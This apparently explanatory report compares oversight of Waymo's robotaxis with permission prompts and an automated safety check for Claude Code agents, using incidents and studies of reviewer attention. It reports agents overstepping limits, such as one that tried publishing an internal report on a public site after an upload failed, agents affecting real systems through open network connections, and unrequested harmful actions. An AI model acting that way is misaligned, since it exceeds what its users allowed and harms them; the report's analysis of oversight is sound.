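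Car companies use simulators, and Aurora was running more than 750,000 simulated tests a day by early 2020. But its engineers had to simulate the physical world, including the sensors and other drivers, and any mistake in the simulation affects the result. A software agent can be tested on a copied database that runs the same software as the original, so that part of the test can be exact.

Running one task 300,000 times gives a very precise failure rate for that task but almost no information about other tasks. Repeated runs are good at exposing inconsistency. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time, if the runs are independent. But if an agent goes wrong only when a shared folder belongs to a colleague on leave, and the test environment contains no such folder, even a million runs won't reveal the problem. To support a claim about real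 work, the test tasks have to vary as much as real tasks do and occur in similar proportions.

Engineers can look for rare failures more directly by causing faults on purpose. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes accelerated tests that corrupt an agent's memory, make its tools time out or change the format of its data. These tests reveal weaknesses quickly, but they don't measure how often the agent fails in use. If engineers make a tool fail in half of all runs, they still need field records to learn how often it fails on an ordinary day. The paper makes the same point about simulated tasks in general, and says that researchers still lack a public collection of field records that pairs agents' failures with how much work the agents did.

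A copy also leaves out most of the outside world. No real people reply to emails, misunderstand them or change their minds halfway through, and nobody else edits the same file at the same time. A company can't copy its bank's payment system or an airline's booking site, so its engineers write stand-ins that behave the way the engineers expect. There are no attackers unless someone on the test team plays one. Copies are also sometimes poorly isolated. The paper mentions cybersecurity evaluations in which agents found open network connections and affected real systems.

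### What an agent's intervention count measures

Because a copy leaves so much out, a company also has to watch its agents in real use, and the easiest thing to count there is how often people step in. In the earlier model's terms, with *f* for the agent's errors and *u* for the chance that nobody stops them, the count per task is

interventions = *f* × (1 − *u*), added up over all kinds of situation, + needless interventions

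The count leaves out the errors that nobody stopped, *f* × *u*, which are the ones that cause harm. A falling count may therefore mean that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped paying attention.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks. An attentive reviewer catches 90 of them and also stops 60 harmless actions, which makes 150 interventions and lets 10 errors through. Six months later the agent still makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, but the reviewer has grown used to approving its work, and catches only 40 errors and stops 10 harmless actions. Interventions per task have fallen by two thirds, which would make the agent appear much better, but the number of errors that get through has risen from 10 to 60.

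The company can find the missing errors by checking a random sample of the tasks that nobody interrupted. In this example, checking 1,000 such tasks would find about one error in the first period and six in the second. The company can also estimate *u* directly by planting known mistakes among the actions waiting for review and counting how many the reviewer catches. Neither method is likely to reveal the table deletion that happens once in 100,000 tasks. For that, the company has to rely on tests in a copy and on limiting the damage.

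The number of interventions shows how much human work the agent still needs, which determines whether it is worth running. It can also show a trend if the tasks, the reviewers and the definition of an intervention stay the same, which they almost certainly did not in Waymo's series. Comparing two companies' agents would require the same conditions, and users sometimes interrupt coding agents just because they have changed their minds. The most useful part of California's old reports was arguably the plain-language description of each cause. An agent's developers could learn what to fix from fifty such descriptions, but not from a rate of one intervention per 200 tasks.

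## Waymo's remote assistants and the San Francisco blackout

The remote assistant who helps a driverless car may work in an office thousands of miles away. Waymo has described in some detail how the assistant and the car communicate.

### How a car asks for help

Suppose a Waymo car reaches a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern, and its software can't determine which lane they close. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car can send that question to a remote assistant. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video to see what happened before the question arrived.

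Some questions need only a yes or a no. For others, the assistant can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. The car then checks the suggestion against its sensor data and may delay or refuse it. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) cites a video in which a car delays following a proposed path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Nobody watches a particular car continuously. An exchange usually ends within seconds, and the assistant then returns to a pool to take the next request from any car in the fleet.

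While it waits for a reply, the car keeps using its own sensors, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem without help. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to pull over somewhere suitable. Aurora says its driverless trucks should likewise leave the freeway safely if no assistant responds. If a stopped car can't continue, a roadside crew has to come and drive it away.

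These fallbacks work only if the car can reach a safe place without help. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, had written earlier in 2025 that he did not know what Waymo's cars did while they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he repeats his argument that a car arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not. Level 4 is the industry's term for a car that needs no person to take over within its operating limits.

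### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to say how often their cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. Waymo called the number a trade secret and added that a count of requests would reveal little because its cars resolve most of them on their own. That objection is fair, but Waymo also withheld the share of sessions that changed the car's driving plan, which Markey had asked for and which would have addressed the objection.

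Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles a week. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

These figures set a loose upper limit on how often assistants answer. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants worked nonstop, they would give 8,400 answers an hour, or about one for every three miles. The true rate must be well below that, since some of the 70 handle collisions and calls from the police, and no company can plan for its staff to be busy every second. The published figures are equally consistent with one answer per ten miles and one per thousand.

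Waymo also reported a median one-way transmission delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office treats such delays as a serious risk. It cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that May Mobility's worst case was 500. The concern is strongest for Tesla, whose operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, and weaker for Waymo, whose assistants don't steer. A message from abroad takes an extra tenth of a second, in which a car moving at 25 mph travels about a metre. But the assistant needs at least a few seconds to look at the scene, and the request may first have to wait for a free assistant.

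### Koopman's four conditions

The companies describe remote assistance as optional advice. Koopman disagrees, arguing that robotaxis currently need it to be viable for general use, except within very tight operating limits. He thinks the safety of remote assistance depends on four conditions.

- **The car has to know when to ask.** Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations for which they lack training. A car that doesn't recognise its own confusion carries on, and the assistant never hears about it.
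- **The assistant has to understand the scene.** Live video may not be enough. An assistant who sees a person lying on the ground needs to know whether the car hit them or they tripped, and a "road closed" sign may be a quarter of a mile behind the car.
- **The assistant needs the time and the means to act.** Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer while traffic keeps moving, and company policy may forbid the assistant to move the car.
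- **Something has to contain the assistant's own mistakes.** If a car asks whether a traffic light is red and the assistant gets it wrong, the car can't be expected to discover the right colour before it enters the junction. Koopman's remedies are training, qualification and monitoring.

Waymo addresses some of this with its rewind function, which helps an assistant understand the scene, and by testing assistants on each type of request before they handle live ones. Waymo says less about how reliably its cars recognise that they need help, a problem Koopman considers far from solved.

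### A wrong answer at a school bus

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, requiring traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next.

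Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because its cars were passing school buses, but in this case the car responded correctly at first, and the assistant's wrong answer led it to pass the bus.

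Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant worked in Michigan and a typical delay of 150 milliseconds is tiny compared with how long the bus was stopped with its stop arms out. The failure may instead have begun when the assistant misread the scene. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account in March.

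Whatever the cause, nothing caught the mistake. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. That is plausible when the assistant proposes a path, because the car's sensors detect a cyclist in the way regardless of what the assistant thinks. A wrong answer to a factual question is harder to reject. The car presumably asked about the bus because its own software hadn't determined the answer, so it had little basis for overruling the assistant.

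It could still have treated the answer as evidence instead of as a fact. As an illustration, suppose the car's software gives a 90% probability that the bus has active signals, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

One chance in twelve of passing children who are boarding a bus is far too high, so the car should stay put and ask another assistant. A second "No" would lower the probability to about 0.1% if the two assistants make their mistakes independently. If both are looking at the same glare on the same camera, the second answer adds much less. Asking twice also doubles the work for these questions, which the assistants can manage on a quiet morning.

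### The blackout of December 20, 2025

At 2:18 p.m. on Saturday, December 20, San Francisco dispatchers sent firefighters to an electrical substation fire that cut power to nearly a third of the city. When the first crew arrived two minutes later, a Waymo car was blocking traffic at the scene, and firefighters had to spend time moving it to make room for the units behind them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waited at intersections and in traffic lanes with their hazard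 lights on.

Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later gave state regulators three figures, which SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area, and they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. The car eventually drove on by itself in 96% of those cases, and somebody had to fetch it in the other 64 or so. The cars averaged nearly two stoppages each, so the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, is counting stoppages rather than cars when it writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

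Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the stalled cars were still on the streets, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked buses or other public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

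The worst documented delay was to an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. A disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way, and it arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. At 5:32, firefighters went to a fire near Grant Avenue, where another Waymo car blocked one of the units. A dispatcher called the hotline about it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. In all, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, one of them 53 minutes long, and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

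The city admits that its records are incomplete and that it can't cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the outage. Its staff were busy with emergencies, so they probably recorded too few incidents. Waymo told regulators that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved during the peak of the outage, while the city's records contain at least four such incidents over the whole day.

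### How the backlog could have formed

If 70 assistants each spend 30 seconds on a request, together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 400 cars ask for help at once, the last car waits almost three minutes, and about 120 cars wait more than two. Any of those 120 cars that stand still for that long would count as stoppages in Waymo's figures. The number 70 is Waymo's worldwide staffing in February 2026, and the 30 seconds is an assumption. Waymo has not published how many assistants were working during the blackout.

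In practice other requests keep arriving. If staff can clear *c* requests a minute and *a* new ones come in, a backlog of *b* requests takes

*b* / (*c* − *a*) minutes

to clear. With 100 ordinary requests a minute, the same 70 assistants have capacity for only 40 more, and the backlog of 400 lasts ten minutes. If the scenes are confusing and each request takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the assistants clear only 70 a minute. The queue then grows by 30 a minute even without a surge. After an hour it contains 1,800 requests, and a new one waits about 26 minutes.

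Those numbers make the blackout harder to explain than it seems from Waymo's account. If all 7,000 crossings took place between the call to the substation and the suspension of service, there were about 32 a minute. Even if every crossing had produced a request, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per request could have handled them all in less than a quarter of their time. So the requests must have come in tight bunches or taken much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 assistants were available, or something else went wrong as well.

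A lost connection is one possible cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars may have needed to reach an assistant. Smith, writing before he had seen Waymo's explanation, also speculated about a lost connection, and about cars rejecting every suggestion they received. He also suspected that Waymo had managed its queue of requests poorly, a weakness he had noticed across the industry. If a company sorts its requests badly, a shortage of assistants can lead to spiralling delays. Photographs from that Saturday showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might have spent time on a car that couldn't move until the one in front of it did.

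Koopman similarly told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". In terms of his conditions, the cars sent requests for help, and the assistants could probably have understood a dark traffic light but did not have the time.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request remote help. It began sending them information about regional power cuts, so that a car at a dark signal can take the outage into account and cross "more decisively". At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and described more training for emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, they would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when the company would have more capacity.

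Having the cars request fewer confirmations is a sensible response to a surge. But each skipped confirmation removes a chance to catch a mistake as well as saving an assistant's time, so the fleet now depends more on the cars detecting when they need help. That is probably a good trade for dark traffic lights, which the cars could already handle, but it would be a worse one for school buses.

It also only helps with power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings both said that large fleets should need extra permits to show that they can cope with large-scale failures. Cummings wanted regulators to require backup remote staff, and Koopman was thinking of earthquakes. Smaller events have already caused trouble. After Waymo cars added to the gridlock around the fireworks on July 4, 2026, the mayor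 of San Francisco asked the state for stricter rules. His letter, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), said that manual overrides for public safety reportedly "did not work as designed". In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

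Another way to prevent an overload is to put fewer cars on the road. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or move requests to another centre if necessary. Reducing the number of cars works best when the overload builds slowly, because in a sudden blackout the cars are already on the street.

### When a software agent asks for help

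A software agent that stops to ask a question usually blocks nobody. If it is sorting a company's invoices and finds two with the same number, it can set them aside, carry on with the rest and wait until the next morning for an answer. The person who answers can open both invoices, call the supplier and take time to think. This makes Koopman's requirement of time and means much easier to meet than on a road. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks what happens if a machine can't stay safe while it waits for help, but for most office work waiting is the safe option.

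Software agents can't always stop and wait. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it locked, so nobody else can use it. An agent talking to a customer can't wait overnight, and one responding to a break-in on a company's network may have only minutes.

A long wait also makes the answer less reliable, because the situation may change. Suppose an agent asks on Friday whether it may delete a folder that nobody has opened for a year, and somebody approves on Monday. If a colleague started using the folder over the weekend, the approval is out of date. A Waymo car keeps checking the road while it waits. An agent can likewise check the folder again just before deleting it, but its developers have to build that in.

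The agent still has to know when to ask. In the example of the shared folder whose untouched files belong to someone on leave, the danger is that the agent sees nothing unusual and never asks. Giving the person more time to respond doesn't help if nobody contacts them. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models' confidence is more accurate, which should help an agent ask at the right moments, but a good average can still hide confident mistakes in rare situations.

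The person also has to understand what they are deciding. Agents have one advantage over cars here, because their work can be logged completely as text and no traffic is moving while somebody reads it. But an agent may have taken 200 steps before it asks, and its question may leave out the step that matters. If it asks to delete 412 files that nobody has opened since last year, the request may sound harmless, but the person needs to know whose files they are. The agent may have left that out because it didn't recognise that it was important. A separate problem is that people may not read what they approve.

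Wrong answers from people are as dangerous for software agents as for the Waymo car in Austin. If an agent asks whether a table is a test copy and a tired engineer mistakenly says yes, the agent has permission to delete the real one. Software offers easier ways to catch the error. The agent can check whether live customers have used the table in the past hour, which takes a second and doesn't depend on the engineer's memory. It can also rename the table and wait a week before deleting it. The Waymo car had no comparable way to test the answer it received before it drove past the bus.

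Agents' questions to human reviewers can surge too, because many agents can depend on the same login service, payment provider or model. If that service fails, or an update makes the model more cautious, they may all start asking at once. Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents that each ask one question per working day, and has ten reviewers who take two minutes per question. The reviewers can keep up, because they can answer 2,400 questions in an eight-hour day. Then an update makes each agent ask three questions a day, and the reviewers fall behind by 3,600 on the first day. Even if the company reverses the update that evening, the reviewers can answer only 400 extra questions a day, so they need nine working days to catch up. An invoice can wait for hours, but perhaps not for nine days, and reviewers with a backlog of 3,600 questions have a strong reason to spend less than two minutes on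 each.

Unlike a robotaxi operator, the company can pause most of the agents without blocking a street, and it can group identical questions and answer them together. If the payment provider is down, one instruction to hold all payments may answer a thousand requests. Waymo did something similar when it sent its whole fleet information about power cuts. But a wrong answer would also go to a thousand agents, so a second reviewer should check any shared answer, even when the queue is long.

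## Approval prompts in Claude Code

A software agent seems able to hand a decision to a person much more easily than a car can, because most office work can wait. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until the second half of 2026, Claude Code by default required the user's permission for most actions, and Anthropic has published figures on how users responded to the prompts.

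### How Claude Code hands over decisions

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, the agent may read some files and then need to run the test, edit a function and install a missing package. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, the agent in "Manual mode" stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer sees a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, and allows or refuses it.

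Plan approval happens once, before the agent edits anything. In "plan mode" the agent studies the code and writes a plan, which the developer can rewrite, send back for more work or accept. When accepting the plan, the developer also chooses whether to approve each edit separately or let the agent make edits without asking.

Developers can also interrupt the agent while it works, and the agent can stop to ask a question, such as which of two designs the developer prefers. The surrounding software enforces permission prompts, so they appear regardless of the model's confidence. The agent's questions, however, depend on the model detecting that it needs help, the ability Koopman considers far from solved in cars.

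### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted, and the median turn took about 45 seconds.

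Switching off approval prompts can raise the interruption rate even if the agent is no worse. Suppose the agent goes in the wrong direction in 15 of every 100 turns. A new user who is asked to approve every step refuses ten of these mistakes at a prompt and interrupts the other five. An experienced user who runs the same agent without prompts can only interrupt, and does so nine times.

In this example, the experienced user also corrects fewer mistakes overall, nine instead of 15. Anthropic interprets more automatic approval together with more interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but like any count of interventions, the interruption rate leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Some interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In 19% of them, the user had received enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. About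 a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The experienced users were also unusual. The comparison included only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. They probably gave the agent harder work than beginners did, and anyone who quit after a bad first week had dropped out of the comparison. Among Anthropic's own staff, the trend went the other way, with interventions per session falling from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

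Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Only 11% of its stops were to request approval before an action.

This suggests that the model can partly detect when a task is difficult, but Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Anthropic says most sessions now start in a mode that nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarification. Waymo made a similar choice after the San Francisco blackout and reduced how often its cars asked for confirmation.

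### The experiment with 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. If nearly all the commands are harmless, an attentive reviewer will also approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts,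 while the automated check did equally well throughout.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it announced the results a week before making the automated check the default for most individual subscribers. It also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a wrong approval couldn't harm their own code or data. On the other hand, they were probably more careful than usual, because they knew somebody was evaluating them and they saw one dangerous command per session, which is surely far more than most developers see.

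The decline after 50 prompts is less certain than the average. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more of the fast clickers. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked. That number matters because a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands. The software company Gusto, which uses the check, reported at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions. A session can contain hundreds of actions, so the check can't be blocking very many of Gusto's.

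Even so, these weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap. A developer protecting real customer data could catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did and still miss most of them.

A person also added little once the check was in place. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so using both together would have caught 943 commands instead of 937. They refused about 5% of the commands that the check let through and about 15% of those it blocked. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that people tend to miss the same commands as the check.

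Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

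An independent survey supports the view that people often approve actions without reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

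Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones could be higher or lower.

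### Why people send back plans

According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. The comparison is a little unfair, because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for improvements, and the user may only want a function renamed. Still, a user who wants a plan changed must have some idea of what it contains.

A plan is easier to judge than a permission prompt because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, which the developer can compare with what they wanted. A permission prompt typically shows a command, and its effects may be hard to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave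 too little information for a sensible decision. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

Wu and colleagues found a hint that better information helps. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to each file, were less likely to approve actions without checking them in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands. Careful developers may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to check actions, but a diff at least gives them something concrete to check.

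Plan approval can't replace later checks, because agents improvise when something goes wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A developer who had approved "upload the report" would have had no reason to expect that. The automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

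### Drivers who supervise partly automated cars

Google saw the same loss of attention more than ten years ago, when it gave self-driving cars to employees for their commutes and filmed what they did. According to press reports collected in *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), people climbed into the back seat and test drivers dozed off. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said it was hard for them to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Google stopped relying on a person in the car to take over and began designing a car without a steering wheel.

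Many cars from other carmakers now steer themselves and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 first-time users of such a system for a month as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. When the car didn't detect hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder. If the driver ignored the reminder, the car gave louder warnings and finally slowed to a stop.

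The drivers covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they had before the warnings escalated. They typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Over the month, they spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else.

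Fourteen people is a small sample, and in about half of the reminders the driver did have a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Still, the reminders closely resemble permission prompts. A driver could clear one by nudging the wheel without looking at the road, just as a developer can approve a command in Claude Code with a keypress without reading it. Counting either response is therefore a very poor way to measure attention.

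*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which a more reliable machine makes its human supervisor less likely to notice a problem and intervene effectively. A visible failure does make people pay more attention, but apparently not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car with a tablet for watching videos. When the car began to swerve into the next lane, the drivers immediately watched the road more. The researchers had expected this caution to fade slowly, but the drivers went back to watching the road less as soon as the swerving stopped. Their trust in the car also recovered completely.

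In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks missed, and in another third it visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Eleven tasks from six people are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern matches that of the swerving car.

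The participants missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. So asking reviewers whether they were sure wouldn't have identified most of the misses.

### Waiting and attention

During a handoff, the work may have to stop while the person gets ready to decide, and the person has to pay attention. Cars and agents differ enormously in how big a problem stopping is, but much less in how much attention the handoff demands.

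A driver asked to take over a moving car has only seconds to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over after the car asked them to. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 79 metres in 2.72 seconds and 575 metres in 19.79 seconds. The distribution also has a long right tail, so a car that allows only the average time gives slower drivers too little.

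When a driver takes over from a car's automation, the danger can keep growing before the car is safe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads, including 2,031 in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those 2,031 cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. This doesn't mean that the takeovers caused the danger, since drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and brakes need a moment to work.

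A coding agent can usually wait as long as the developer likes. One handoff adds little delay, but many add up. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that with a prompt for every file change and command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". If a task needs 40 approvals and the developer checks in every ten minutes, the task takes almost seven hours, most of which the agent may spend waiting. This gives people a strong reason to turn the prompts off. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

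Having more time doesn't guarantee that people pay more attention, either. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants could move on when they were satisfied with their solution. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though many of them could have taken longer. For drivers, Liang and colleagues found that more time helps only up to a point, and that results get worse if the request to take over comes much too early.

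Supervising agents is also tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous

Nobody has published how often a real permission prompt is dangerous, but an assumed rate of one in 10,000 shows how the costs work out. A company with 400 developers who each answer 100 prompts a day gets through a million prompts in 25 working days. A hundred of those are dangerous. The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment would give these results:

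| Who reviews the prompts | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| People, at the average rate | 14 | 86 |
| People who have already answered 50 prompts | 5 | 95 |
| The automated check | 89 | 11 |
| The check and a person | 90 | 10 |

The figures for people may well be optimistic, because each tester saw a dangerous command within a single session, whereas each of these developers would see one about every 100 working days. If people also rejected 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they would refuse 30,000 actions to stop those 14, mostly for reasons unrelated to danger.

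Most of the actions that pass would probably do limited damage, since Anthropic's February study classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. In the earlier formula for expected loss, though, a million interruptions reduce *u*, the chance that nobody stops an error, only from 100% to about 86%.

The developers could read the prompts more carefully, but at 30 seconds each, reading 10,000 of them to find one dangerous command takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. At $100 an hour, the company would pay about $8,300 for each dangerous command caught, assuming the developers miss none. That would be worth paying to prevent the $50,000 table deletion in the earlier example, but not if a good backup had already reduced the cost of a deletion to $500.

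### Asking less often

A better approach is to remove the prompts that don't need a person. A sandbox can do this by limiting what an agent's commands can reach, so that commands within those limits run without approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. If all the removed prompts were harmless, a rate of one dangerous prompt in 10,000 would rise to one in 1,600. Reviewers would have far less to read, but dangerous prompts would still be so rare that few reviewers would expect one.

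In the automated check, a second AI model reviews the agent's proposed actions, lets safe ones run and blocks those that appear destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. By November 2026, new interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code used this check by default on every plan, according to Anthropic. Less than a year earlier, the default was to ask a person about each action.

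If the agent asks the developer only when the check has blocked something, the developer gets few questions, and a good share of them may concern real problems. Anthropic's experiment tested only the ordinary stream of prompts, so we don't yet know whether people would read these questions more carefully.

Developers seem to want something like this. When Wu and colleagues asked when an agent should check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Ambiguous instructions are harder to detect automatically. For example, a check can detect a command that deletes a database but may miss that the developer meant a different one.

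Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That makes sense if such changes are infrequent and the reviewer sees what they will affect, but much less sense if the reviewer has already answered dozens of prompts that day. The automated check shares a weakness with copied agents. Every session uses much the same check, so a harmful command that it doesn't recognise may get through at thousands of companies on the same day.

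## The Replit database deletion and the limits of undo

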